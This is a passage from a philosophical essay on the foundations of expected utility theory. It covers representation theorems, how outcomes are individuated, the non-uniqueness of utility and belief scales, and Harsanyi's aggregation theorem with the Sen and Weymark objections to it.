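This answer hardly applies to the half-asleep coffee drinker, who doesn't form even the moderately detailed judgement. But the woman considering her doctor's treatment probably does compare whole prospects, and an ideal agent could compare all of them. Thoma herself allows that real utilities might help to explain people's preferences where they have such detailed attitudes. Her argument therefore damages mentalism more as an account of how people shop than as an account of how an ideal agent decides. Still, it means that even with an ideal agent, we can't read what she likes about an outcome directly from her utility function.

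### The parent who wants to toss a coin

Whether an agent satisfies the axioms also depends on how much detail the description of outcomes includes. The LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory* discusses a parent who has one car to give away and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her son and to her daughter, but she would rather toss a fair coin than choose either, because that gives both children a chance.

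This violates independence. F is an even mixture of S and D. Because she is indifferent between S and D, she can replace D with S inside the mixture without changing its place in her ranking. The result is an even mixture of S and S, which is just S. She must therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the car to her son. Calculating expected utility leads to the same conclusion. If S and D both have a utility of 1, F has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

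Most people would think her preference is reasonable. The obvious way to reconcile it with expected utility theory is to say that the coin changes what she gets. Let S′ be "my son gets the car by winning a fair toss", and D′ the same for her daughter. If S′ and D′ each have a utility of 1.1, then F, an even mixture of the two, also has an expected utility of 1.1, and she is right to prefer it.

The post warns that this repair undermines the theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care about the source of the probabilities. The standard construction treats outcomes as prizes that can go into any gamble, with any probability. Measuring the utility of S′ therefore requires the parent to rank an option that gives her S′ for certain. But if her son is certain to win, the toss isn't fair. A behaviourist who defines preference by what the parent would choose has to make sense of a choice that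 nobody could offer her. A mentalist is slightly better off, since the parent can at least judge how good it is that her son has the car and her daughter had a fair chance of it. Jeffrey's theory avoids the impossible gambles because its agents rank propositions instead.

The post's preferred solution is instead to read the axioms as being only about *strong* preferences, those for which the agent would accept some risk of losing what matters most in the context. The parent may then favour the coin as long as she wouldn't accept such a risk to use it. The axioms would still rule out preferring a gamble that gives each child a 49 per cent chance of the car and leaves a 2 per cent chance that neither gets it. But a parent who cares about fairness might well accept that 2 per cent, and it is hard to see why she would be irrational. The redescription can allow for her preference. If the outcome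 with no car has a utility of 0, the gamble is worth 0.98 × 1.1 = 1.078, which is more than the 1 she gets by simply handing over the keys.

### How any behaviour can maximise some utility

The problem is that anyone's preferences can be repaired in this way. Suppose a muddled traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Her preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. But we could remove the cycle by treating "Amsterdam when the alternative was Bangkok" and "Amsterdam when the alternative was Cardiff" as different outcomes, with the first at the bottom of her ranking and the second at the top. Thoma notes that if we describe outcomes finely enough, no outcome ever occurs twice, so nobody's actions could reveal a cycle.

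Independence is just as easy to satisfy if the description of each prize includes the gamble it came from. When numbers can represent an agent's ranking of gambles, we can write V(G) for the number assigned to gamble G and give every prize in G the utility V(G). The expected utility of G is then an average of equal numbers, which is V(G), so the agent maximises expected utility whatever her attitude to risk. Allais's subjects could be described this way, and so could someone who ranks gambles by the number of letters in their names.

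The extreme case is a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. A man maximises such a function whether he burns his savings or invests them. Putting the act into the outcome does not obviously misuse the formalism, since Jeffrey defined outcomes so that each one entails both an act and a state of the world.

All of this is consistent with the representation theorem. When the list of outcomes is fixed, as with sums of money, the axioms rule out many patterns of choice, including some that people actually show. But we learn nothing from the claim that someone maximises *some* utility function until we know how finely the outcomes are described. We also can't predict anything from a function that rewards whatever the agent does, because we can't write it down until the agent has acted.

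Someone who thinks utility measures desirability can reject this function immediately, because the man who burned his savings may have wanted very much to keep them, and the function's figures would then be wrong. A formalist has no independent quantity to compare the function with, and so needs a rule about which descriptions to allow.

### Which limits each side can accept

A behaviourist who wants to predict choices can decide how to describe the outcomes before looking at what the agent chooses. Economists often do something like this when they treat the objects of preference as bundles of goods. If the agent's choices are then inconsistent, the model has failed, and nobody may rescue it by inventing a new outcome afterwards. This is a sensible rule for a science, but it doesn't help us judge the parent. If the economist has listed only who gets the car, the parent can fairly reply that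 he left out something she cares about.

James Dreier argues that we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances. Behaviourists can accept this rule, since it relies only on preference. It lets the parent distinguish S′ from S. Unfortunately, it also seems to excuse the muddled traveller's cycle of preferences if she really prefers Amsterdam-instead-of-Cardiff to Amsterdam-instead-of-Bangkok, and the cycle is some evidence that she does.

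Philip Pettit proposes a stricter rule, on which outcomes count as different only if they differ in some quality the agent cares about, and her caring can't itself consist in preferences between outcomes. The parent cares about fairness in general, and would presumably show it when sharing out cake or bedtime stories. The traveller may have no comparable concern that distinguishes her two trips to Amsterdam. Mentalists can easily adopt this rule, but a strict behaviourist can't, because it depends on an attitude that isn't a pattern of choice between outcomes. Thoma believes in simple desires, like the one for the taste of coffee, and denies only that decision theory's preferences are states of mind. She could use those desires to limit the descriptions, but then the account of what an agent's options are would depend on desires as well as beliefs.

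Broome's rule is based on reasons instead. We may treat two outcomes as different only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. He also gives a version that allows descriptions as detailed as one likes, but requires the agent to be indifferent between two outcomes if it would be irrational to prefer either. Under both versions, the parent's preferences are acceptable if fairness is a reasonable thing to care about. The traveller's are not acceptable if the mere fact that Cardiff was the alternative gives her no reason to like Amsterdam more. But if she could explain that turning down Bangkok for Amsterdam feels timid, while turning down Cardiff doesn't, we might have to accept the distinction.

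Broome's rule seems to give the right answers, but it makes decision theory less neutral than it looked. The axioms were supposed to test only whether an agent's preferences are consistent with each other, whatever the agent prefers. Under Broome's rule, we can't apply that test until we have decided which differences it is reasonable to care about. A formalist can accept this and still hold that utility numbers measure nothing beyond preference, but she can't also say that an agent's choices alone determine whether the agent has a utility function.

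## Whether an agent's preferences fix a single utility function

Suppose we have agreed how finely to describe the outcomes, and an agent's preferences satisfy every axiom. The theorem then yields a utility function for her. If we rank gambles by averaging the utilities, we are free to choose only the function's zero and unit. If we allow other ways of combining the utilities, many other functions fit her preferences equally well.

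In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves distinguishes two ways a function can relate to a ranking of gambles. A function that assigns numbers to gambles "represents" the ranking if the higher-ranked gamble always gets the higher number. A function that assigns numbers to outcomes "expectationally represents" the ranking if the higher-ranked gamble always has the higher expected value. The theorem's uniqueness result covers only functions that expectationally represent the agent's preferences.

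### Equal steps and unequal steps

Suppose a second traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff. If we rank gambles by their probability-weighted average utility, her utilities can be 0 for Amsterdam, 1 for Bangkok and 2 for Cardiff. We could instead assign the cities 1, 2 and 4 and rank gambles by their geometric mean, raising each number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff then gets 1^½ × 4^½ = 1 × 2 = 2, the same as Bangkok.

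| Option | Average, using 0, 1, 2 | Geometric mean, using 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |
| Even chance of Amsterdam or Bangkok | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Bangkok | 1 | 2 |
| Even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff | 1 | 2 |
| Even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff | 1.5 | 2.83 |
| ¾ chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam | 1.5 | 2.83 |
| Cardiff | 2 | 4 |

The options rank in the same order in both columns, ties included, and so would any other gambles over these cities. Each new label is 2 raised to the power of the old one, and multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents. The geometric mean is therefore 2 raised to the power of the old expected utility, so it rises whenever the expected utility does.

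But moving from Bangkok to Cardiff adds as much as moving from Amsterdam to Bangkok on the old scale, and twice as much on the new one. Ratios of differences are the same on every valid scale only if "valid" means "suitable for averaging". On every scale suitable for the geometric mean, Cardiff's number is as many times Bangkok's as Bangkok's is Amsterdam's. This stays true if we multiply all the numbers by a positive constant or raise them all to the same positive power. Squaring them, for example, turns 1, 2 and 4 into 1, 4 and 16.

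We can relabel the utilities in any way that keeps the outcomes in order, as Arrow did by squaring them, and still represent the same preferences if we undo the relabelling before we average. The resulting functions share only the order of the outcomes. The economist Amartya Sen used this fact against Harsanyi's attempt to derive utilitarianism from expected utility theory, as did Weymark (2005) in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*.

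### Degrees of belief that are not probabilities

The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that an agent's preferences do not fix a single set of degrees of belief either. The preferences from which Savage derived a unique set of probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

In his example, we multiply every probability by 9 and add 1. The walker who thinks rain 60 per cent likely then has a degree of belief of 6.4 in rain and 4.6 in no rain. Degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, and to get the degree of belief that one of two incompatible things will happen, we add the numbers for each and subtract 1. To value an act, we now multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the degree of belief in it, subtract the utility from the product, and add up the results.

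With the walker's first set of utilities (10 for dry with free hands, 5 with the umbrella, 0 for wet), leaving the umbrella at home has a value of (4.6 × 10 − 10) + (6.4 × 0 − 0) = 36. Taking it has a value of (4.6 × 5 − 5) + (6.4 × 5 − 5) = 45. These values are nine times the ordinary expected utilities of 4 and 5, so the walker takes the umbrella under either calculation.

Zynda concluded that being *representable* as having probabilities is not the same as having them. Anyone who uses the theorems to show that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability must therefore treat talk of degrees of belief as a mere device, treat it as purely qualitative, or find another reason, such as simplicity, to think that only the probabilistic description is true.

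### Holmes with Moriarty's desires

Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems can neither define degrees of belief and utilities nor justify the instruction to have probabilistic beliefs and maximise expected utility. They remark that a bank machine could be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one.

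Their main example is a Sherlock Holmes who at first maximises expected utility perfectly. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to endanger her, yet he prefers the course of action that will keep her safe. Since his preferences haven't changed, the theorem still assigns him his old utilities.

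Functionalists, who tie desires to their effects on preference, will doubt that two agents with the same preferences can have different desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply that functionalism adds an assumption about minds that the representation theorem doesn't contain. They also think it gives preference too large a role. Desires and beliefs are also connected with fear, anger and memory, which can interfere with what we prefer. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

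The missing assumption is that if an agent's preferences fit a unique pair of probability and utility functions, those functions describe what she really believes and wants. Meacham and Weisberg, following the philosopher David Christensen, call this Representation Accuracy and pose a dilemma for its defenders. If it is an empirical claim, nobody has evidence for it, because real people reliably violate the axioms. They compare it to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires, which we can't refute but have no reason to believe. If it is a definition, then anyone who has utilities automatically maximises their expectation, and telling an agent to do so is pointless.

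Without Representation Accuracy, the axioms permit an agent to act against his own strongest desire. Suppose Jones wants above all to drink the glass of aged whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. He violates no axiom as long as his preferences match those of some possible puritan.

The lack of evidence is less of a problem for a theory of ideal agents than for a theory of people, since we can stipulate what an ideal agent is like. But if we stipulate that her preferences follow the averages of her real desires, we have assumed the rule that the theorem was supposed to justify. A formalist can accept the definitional option more easily. She will say that the advice is in the axioms, which still forbid the first traveller to prefer Dublin to the Bangkok–Amsterdam gamble, and that the utility function summarises it. Meacham and Weisberg would answer that the theorem then justifies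 nothing, because we started from the axioms.

### Which representations are the same

One might hope that these alternatives differ only in notation, as metres differ from feet. Edward Elliott works out when this is so in the 2026 draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. His main subject is belief, and he describes six ways to represent a single ranking of acts. Applied to the walker, they look like this (the even odds in the last row are one choice among many):

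| Belief in rain, and in no rain | How to value an act | Which realists count it as the standard description rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Multiply utilities by beliefs and add | This is the standard description |
| 6 and 4 | The same | Scalar and structural realists |
| 6.4 and 4.6 | Zynda's rule | Structural realists |
| 3.98 and 2.51 | Raise each belief to the power of the utility, and multiply | Structural realists |
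| 0.66 and 0.46 | Convert the beliefs back with a "risk function", then average | None |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Average utilities that differ between rain and no rain | None |

Constructivists, who think the numbers only describe preferences, must count all six sets of numbers as equivalent. A numerical realist thinks at most one set is correct, so they must treat the six as rival claims about the walker's mind. A scalar realist allows a change of unit, so multiplying all the beliefs by ten makes no difference.

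Elliott prefers structural realism and explains it by analogy with length. Two planks measuring 1 and 2 metres make 3 metres when laid end to end. We could instead record each length as 2 raised to the power of its length in metres. The planks would then measure 2 and 4 separately and 8 together, so we would multiply where we used to add. We would also have to rewrite the laws of physics. For example, Hooke's law makes the force on a spring proportional to its extension. An unstretched spring has an extension of 0 metres, which becomes 1 on the new scale, so the old formula would wrongly give it a force and we would need a new one to describe the same spring.

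Elliott counts two decision theories as having the same structure only if one fixed rule converts each degree of belief in one theory into a degree of belief in the other, and another fixed rule does the same for utilities. Beliefs and utilities must remain independent of each other, and every combination of them must lead to the same preferences as its translation. Zynda's version passes this test, but the version with a risk function, as usually interpreted, fails because it adds an attitude to risk that has no role in the standard theory.

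Elliott's examples mostly concern belief, but he also says that utilities are unique up to zero and unit only if we hold the averaging rule fixed. His test allows us to convert utilities as well as beliefs. If we convert 0, 1 and 2 into 1, 2 and 4 by a fixed rule and use the geometric mean, we get the same preferences for every agent. So a structural realist about utility can say that the second traveller's two steps are equal on both scales, as equal differences on one and equal ratios on the other. We also needn't accept the suggestion in Zynda's discussion that only what all the descriptions share is real. The metre scale and the multiplying scale don't have addition in common, but "this plank is twice as long as that one" still describes a fact.

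The analogy is incomplete in one respect. We know what "twice as long" means for planks because we can lay two equal planks end to end. For desires, the obvious counterpart of this procedure is to use gambles. Someone who thinks desire has an independent strength must believe that there is another way to compare differences in desire, and it might give different results from gambles.

The choices of the woman who refused her doctor's treatment fit more than one utility function. They fit utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 for death, forty years and eighty years if she averages them. They also fit the figures she reports, 0, ½ and 1, if she raises each figure to the power 0.152 before averaging, because ½ raised to that power is 0.9. She means her figures as a claim about her desires, which the first set contradicts, though we could treat her figures as only a second notation.

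### Utilities that vary with the state of the world

In the last row of the table, the walker thinks rain is as likely as not. We compensate by multiplying all her utilities by 1.2 if it rains and by 0.8 if it doesn't. Being dry with an umbrella is now worth 6 in the rain and 4 otherwise, which averages to 5. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0 in the rain and 8 otherwise, which averages to 4. These are the original expected utilities, so she makes the same choices, but she has a different opinion about the weather and cares more about what happens to her when it rains.

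Elliott counts this as a different state of mind. No fixed rule converts the old utilities into the new ones, since 5 has become both 6 and 4. A constructivist can't recognise any difference, because the walker's preferences are the same. This seems to be a serious problem for constructivism. Whether she thinks rain more likely than not is an ordinary question, and one would expect it to have an answer.

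Standard theorems avoid the problem by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Choices can reveal some violations of this assumption. For example, if someone prefers ice cream to soup on hot days and soup to ice cream on cold ones, her preferences violate one of Savage's axioms. The walker's preferences satisfy all of the axioms, so offering her more bets could not reveal her change of mind. Meacham and Weisberg note that our own utilities arguably do vary by state. If so, a theorem that assumes constant utilities will misdescribe us even when our preferences are consistent.

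### Reading a mind from its preferences

Functionalists such as Lewis need preferences to reveal much more than this. Lewis and the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person, including how she is disposed to behave, and has to work out what she believes, wants and means. Both thought decision theory could give the interpreter a starting point. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that the interpreter faces a trilemma: each available theorem leaves her mind undetermined, requires too much of her preferences, or requires information he can't get.

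Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis and Davidson relied on, leaves too much undetermined. If we give a certainty such as "it will rain or it won't" a desirability of zero, a person's preferences determine only the product of each proposition's probability and its desirability. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, Karla considers two propositions: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. Suppose the London proposition has a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 0.25, and the Copenhagen one has 0.3 and 0.1. The products are 0.1 and 0.03. But probabilities of 0.2 and 0.24, with desirabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, give the same products. Karla thinks the London proposition is more likely under the first assignment, but less likely under the second.

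We can extend the second description to everything else Karla considers by multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 minus twice its old desirability, and dividing its old desirability by the same amount. Her ranking of propositions stays the same, provided that no desirability on the old scale reaches 0.5. But this is more than a change of unit, because the London proposition used to be 2½ times as far above zero as the Copenhagen one and is now four times as far. So in Jeffrey's theory, preferences can fail to fix the relative sizes of the steps in desirability, even though both descriptions use averaging. They would fix them if Karla's desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower bound, because any such conversion would then make some probability negative. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that a person must have unbounded desires to have a mind.

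Savage's theory determines the probabilities, but only if Karla has preferences among acts that nobody could perform. For every consequence, she must be able to rank an act that produces it in every state of the world. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu later reduced the requirement to two such acts. Even so, if Karla thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, she must consider an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.

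Other theorists keep Jeffrey's framework and add information to it. Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla believes more strongly, but these are part of what the interpreter is trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if there is chicken, there will be white wine" and "if there is beef, there will be beer". The interpreter can offer Karla chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no choice between meals would show which conditional she would prefer to be true.

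The trilemma is a problem for functionalists who think a person's dispositions to choose settle what she believes and desires. It isn't a problem for formalists, who deny that there are any facts about belief and desire beyond those dispositions, so Hattiangadi and Stefánsson set them aside. A functionalist can avoid the trilemma by appealing to more than choices, but then the theorem is no longer the main basis for attributing beliefs and desires.

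### Reasons for choosing the averaged scale

The simplicity of averaging is a good reason to use the averaged scale if we only want a convenient notation. It is weaker, though not worthless, as evidence about someone's desires. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data, and "she averages her utilities" is simpler than "she raises them to the power 0.152 first". But the woman's own report is also data, and we would have to dismiss it to accept the simpler theory.

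A better reason would be that the averaged numbers explain things other than choices between gambles. Meacham and Weisberg defend the reality of degrees of belief in this way. You would hardly need to think before choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. You might take longer to choose between staking it on Bush being an alien and on Dick Cheney being one, presumably because your degrees of belief in these are closer together. A realist about utility could similarly look at how hard the second traveller would work to get from Amsterdam to Bangkok, and from Bangkok to Cardiff. Equal effort would support 0, 1 and 2. If she worked twice as hard to get from Bangkok to Cardiff, that would be some evidence that 1, 2 and 4 measure her desires and that she doesn't average them.

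The reply that the difference is only notational works when we translate the rule along with the numbers and make no further claim about either, but people often do make one. The forum post *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* objects to treating "geometric averaging" and "logarithmic utility" as interchangeable, because two procedures can be mathematically equivalent and still express different intuitions. Someone may rank gambles by a geometric mean because she thinks that is the right way to respond to uncertainty, without thinking that large amounts matter less to her than they seem to.

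### Starting from utilities instead

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, works in the opposite direction, taking an agent's degrees of belief and utilities as given and asking what she ought to prefer. He starts from a weak principle of dominance, that she should prefer one act to another if it has a better outcome in every state. He then adds a principle about trade-offs: if one act is better by a certain amount in some states, and the other is better by the same amount in equally probable states, she should be indifferent between them.

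Suppose an agent can have either one unit of utility for certain or a bet that pays three units if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The trade-off principle lets her move 1½ units from heads to tails without making the bet better or worse. The bet then yields 1½ units either way, so it beats the certain unit by dominance.

Easwaran proves that under certain conditions these principles never conflict, so he doesn't have to assume that rational preferences are consistent. If probabilities are finely divisible, the principles also imply every strict preference that expected utility theory does between acts with bounded utilities. They settle some cases where expected utilities are infinite, too. For example, they rank the St. Petersburg game with a side bet that wins three units on heads and loses one on tails above the game alone.

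On this approach, it matters which numbers are the real ones. If the second traveller's utilities are 0, 1 and 2, she should be indifferent between Bangkok and an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff. If they are 1, 2 and 4, the gamble has an expected utility of 2½, which is higher than Bangkok's 2, so her actual indifference is a mistake.

Easwaran doesn't explain what makes one set of utility differences the real one, and he admits that an answer might lead back to representation theorems. A cautious person is also likely to reject his trade-off principle, since she may not think that a gain in a good state makes up for an equal loss in a bad one. Easwaran suspects that a modified principle could accommodate risk-weighted theories such as Buchak's. He has shown how to derive expected utility theory from real utilities without starting from preferences, provided that equal gains and losses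 cancel out.

### What each reading has to give up

If utility is an independent quantity, an agent's choices between gambles depend on both how strongly she desires each outcome and how she combines those strengths. We can't infer either from her choices alone. The theorem is therefore evidence that Bangkok lies halfway between the other cities in desirability only if there is already reason to think she values a gamble by the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' desirability. Testing whether she does requires separate evidence of how strongly she desires the outcomes.

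A functionalist can use the averaged scale with some confidence as long as effort, regret and the agent's own reports roughly agree with it. If they consistently supported the values 1, 2 and 4 instead, she would have to decide whether a desire's role in gambles matters more than its other roles, and she couldn't use a representation theorem to decide that.

Formalists are the least affected if preferences don't fix a single utility function, because they never took differences in utility to represent anything beyond preferences between gambles. But they must give up Bernoulli's explanation that a poor man sells his lottery ticket for less than its average payout because each additional ducat adds less to his satisfaction. Averaging the logarithms of his possible fortunes ranks gambles in the same order as taking the geometric mean of those fortunes. We could therefore say instead that he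 values every ducat equally but ranks gambles by the geometric mean rather than the ordinary average. For a formalist, these are two descriptions of the same preferences, and neither explains why he sold the ticket.

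## Whether utility measures how good outcomes are

The poor man with the lottery ticket could say that selling it is better for him, which is a reason that isn't about his desires. We can rank gambles by how good they are for a person, not only by the person's preferences. If the ranking by goodness satisfies the axioms, the representation theorem yields a utility function for it too. On one version of the substantive reading, this function measures how good each outcome is for the person, so equal increases in utility are equal gains in well-being.

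Reading utility as a measure of how good outcomes are depends on the claim that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when its expected good for that person is greater. Broome (1992) calls this claim "Bernoulli's hypothesis" in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*.

The axioms don't imply Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that one gamble is better than another exactly when it has a higher expectation of good. They guarantee only that better gambles have a higher expected value of *some* function, which may not measure how much better one outcome is than another. In Broome's example, someone's day is good in proportion to the hours they spend thinking about philosophy. Suppose that the better gamble for this person is always the one with the higher average *square root* of hours. An hour for certain then scores 1, and an even chance of two hours or none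 scores about 0.71. All the axioms hold, but Bernoulli's hypothesis is false, because the certain hour is better even though both options have the same expectation of good.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up well-being

The hypothesis matters most in an argument about utilitarianism. Utilitarians think that one state of affairs is better than another if it contains more total well-being. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that well-being should be added up. Harsanyi offered a proof of this assumption in 1955.

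Harsanyi mostly wrote about preferences, but Greaves restates his "aggregation theorem" in terms of what is better. There is a fixed group of people. For each of them, we rank gambles by how good they are for that person, and we also rank the gambles by how good they are overall. The theorem has three premises:

- The overall ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Each person's ranking satisfies them too.
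- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is a *Pareto* condition.)

We can therefore choose a utility function for each person so that the gamble with the higher expected sum of utilities always ranks higher overall.

The sum appears because mixing gambles averages their values. If two gambles give every person the same expected utility, the Pareto condition makes them equally good overall, so overall value depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. When we mix two gambles half and half, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values in the two gambles, and the axioms imply the same for overall value. A rule that always preserves averages in this way must multiply each person's expected utility by a fixed weight and add the results, perhaps with a constant.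 We can then remove the weights by rescaling each person's utilities.

Harsanyi concluded from his theorem that utilitarianism is true. The theorem is about sums of utilities, while utilitarians care about the sum of well-being, so he also needed Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that utility measures well-being.

### Two patients and two totals

The woman who refused her doctor's treatment shows how the two sums can differ. Suppose a hospital has two patients like her, and her ranking correctly orders gambles by how good they are for each patient. Suppose she is also right that each year adds as much to a patient's good as any other. The hospital can either give one patient eighty years while the other dies at once, or give each thirty years.

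If eighty years count as 1 unit of well-being, thirty years count as 0.375. To get a utility that fits her ranking, we raise this figure to the power 0.152, as before, which gives 0.86.

| | Eighty years for one, immediate death for the other | Thirty years for both |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75 |
| Total utility | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.86 + 0.86 = 1.72 |

A utilitarian who adds up well-being will choose the eighty years. Harsanyi's premises favour thirty years for both, if we also treat the patients alike.

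We can check this without the theorem by imagining that the hospital tosses a coin to decide who gets the eighty years. The toss gives each patient an expected utility of ½, so thirty years for certain is better for both of them, and by the Pareto condition it is better overall. But if it doesn't matter which patient gets the eighty years, independence makes the toss exactly as good as simply giving them to one patient. So thirty years for both must also be better than eighty years for one. (The parent who wanted to toss a coin for the car would object to this use of independence, and the economist Peter Diamond criticised Harsanyi's first premise in 1967.)

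The patients' caution about their own lives has become a preference for equality between them. Broome's *General and Personal Good* emphasises this connection. The theorem supports utilitarianism if people should be neutral about risks to their own good. If avoiding such risks is better for them, it supports something like prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

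### The objection from Sen and Weymark

Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. In 1986 he complained that Harsanyi's companion theorem, about an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone in society, contains "no independent concept of individual utilities". The same complaint applies to the aggregation theorem. A utility function may be useful for predicting how someone ranks gambles, but we needn't use it whenever we talk about that person's welfare.

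Weymark sharpened the objection by pointing out that whether the overall ranking is a sum of people's numbers depends on the choice of scale. If we describe the patients by their well-being, the same ranking is a sum of their numbers each raised to the power 0.152, not a plain sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish two objections. Sen's is that utility may not be what utilitarians meant by well-being, and Weymark's is that the axioms don't require us to describe anyone by the numbers we average.

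The theorem also provides no way to compare utilities between people, because each patient's utility function has its own arbitrary unit. The table relies on the assumption that immediate death has the same value for both patients, and that eighty years of life does too. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi proved at most a "weighted" utilitarianism, in which some people's well-being might count for more, but she sets this problem aside because it would remain even if Bernoulli's hypothesis were true.

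Harsanyi never really answered the main objection. He replied that Sen was proposing to evaluate policies by a sum of utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare, and he called this a "camouflage operation". Sen wrote an imaginary conversation in which one speaker asks what the other's welfare numbers stand for, if not utilities. The other answers that they reflect his introspection on the subject, and that he presumes the first speaker's numbers do too.

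### Whether "well-being" had a scale

Greaves thinks this exchange failed because both men relied on bad theories of meaning. Harsanyi may have believed that a quantity means nothing unless we have a procedure for measuring it. That is too strict, since any measurement physicists could use to define mass already involves force or some other theoretical notion. Sen seems to have believed that introspection was enough to give his numbers a meaning, which is too lenient. If someone invents the word "blorg" and asks whether the Prime Minister's house is blorg, he doesn't explain the question by assuring us that he can introspect the answer.

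Her own diagnosis relies on an example about cubic packages. A team has to carry cubes of different sizes through doorways of different widths, and someone asks, "If my package is twice as big as yours, do I need a doorway twice as wide?" Everyone knows which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. The answer is yes only on the first meaning, and it isn't clear from ordinary usage which one is meant.

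Greaves suggests that the meaning of "well-being" was partly indeterminate before decision theory. People knew what it was for one life to go better than another, but the way they used the word didn't determine a single scale of how much better. If so, the early utilitarians' claim that we should maximise total well-being was also partly indeterminate, and Harsanyi could not have proved or refuted it as it stood. He could only choose one of the permissible meanings and find out whether the claim was true on that meaning, which he did without explaining that he was doing it. Physicists did something similar with "mass". As Newton's followers used it, the word was arguably indeterminate between two quantities that relativity theory distinguishes, and later textbook writers chose one.

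This diagnosis would fail if some other scale were clearly the real measure of how good outcomes are, so Greaves looks for alternatives. Distorting utility, for example by squaring it, easily produces another scale, but such a scale is arbitrary and still depends on gambles. She knows of only three proposals that don't depend on gambles.

One way to measure differences in well-being is to count steps of happiness. Suppose well-being is nothing but happiness, and that between any two levels of happiness there are only finitely many others. We can then define the difference between two levels as the number of steps from one to the other. Francis Edgeworth explored a version of this idea in 1881. The assumptions are questionable, and the steps needn't matter equally. There might be far more steps between two blissful states than between two miserable ones, even where we would judge the two improvements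 equally large.

Another proposal is to wait for neuroscientists to discover what happiness depends on. If it turned out to depend on how often a certain type of neuron fires, or on the concentration of a hormone, we could use that quantity as the scale.

The remaining proposal applies the mathematics of expected utility theory to the ingredients of a life instead of to chances. If health, housing, education and food each contributed to the goodness of a life independently of the others, we could represent that goodness as the sum of their contributions, and only the zero and unit of the scale would be arbitrary. Greaves doubts that these ingredients are independent. A garden, for example, is probably worth less to someone too ill to go outside.

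To choose between these scales and utility, Greaves uses a common theory of what fixes the meaning of words. On this theory, a word refers to whatever makes the best sense of how people use it, with a preference for natural quantities over contrived ones. Utility fits our use of "well-being" quite well, because it comes from judgments about which gambles are better for someone and so reflects how much a change matters. A firing rate might be more natural but needn't reflect how much a change matters. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" either always referred to a scale that agrees with utility or was indeterminate between such a scale and others.

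In the example of the philosopher, good is proportional to hours of thought, but risk is bad. We understand this easily because hours come with a scale and the example stipulates that good follows it. So the ease of understanding it is weaker evidence than it might seem against the claim that utility is the only sensible scale of well-being. It is harder to say what would make the stipulation true of an actual person.

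### Broome's defence

Broome also doubts that we have a clear concept of how *much* better one thing is than another, though he says utilitarianism needs one (quoted in Greaves). But he gives a reason beyond convenience for choosing utility as the measure. We weigh goods against each other between possible outcomes, between people and between times in a life, and Broome defends Bernoulli's hypothesis by combining these contexts.

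The patients' utilities were meant only for weighing one patient's chances, but given the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, they also determine how the hospital should weigh one patient against the other. Going from immediate death to thirty years raises utility by 0.86, and going from thirty years to eighty raises it by 0.14. The first change therefore outweighs the second both in a gamble for one patient and in a choice between two. If someone insists that the second change still contains more good, we can ask what difference the extra good makes, since it doesn't make the second change outweigh the first in either case.

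The third context, time, is hard to reconcile with the woman's description of her own case. Suppose we add a Pareto condition for times, on which a gamble that is at least as good for her at every time is at least as good for her as a whole. Her utility must then be a sum of utilities for the separate times, by the same reasoning as in Harsanyi's theorem. If every year is equally good and carries equal weight, forty years must have half the utility of eighty, not 0.9 of it. She would therefore have to give more weight to the early years, deny that the years are equally good, or reject the condition about times. She could reject it on the grounds that she cares about avoiding any outcome in which she has hardly any years at all, as well as about how likely she is to be alive in each year. This reply is coherent, but the contexts then no longer support a single scale.

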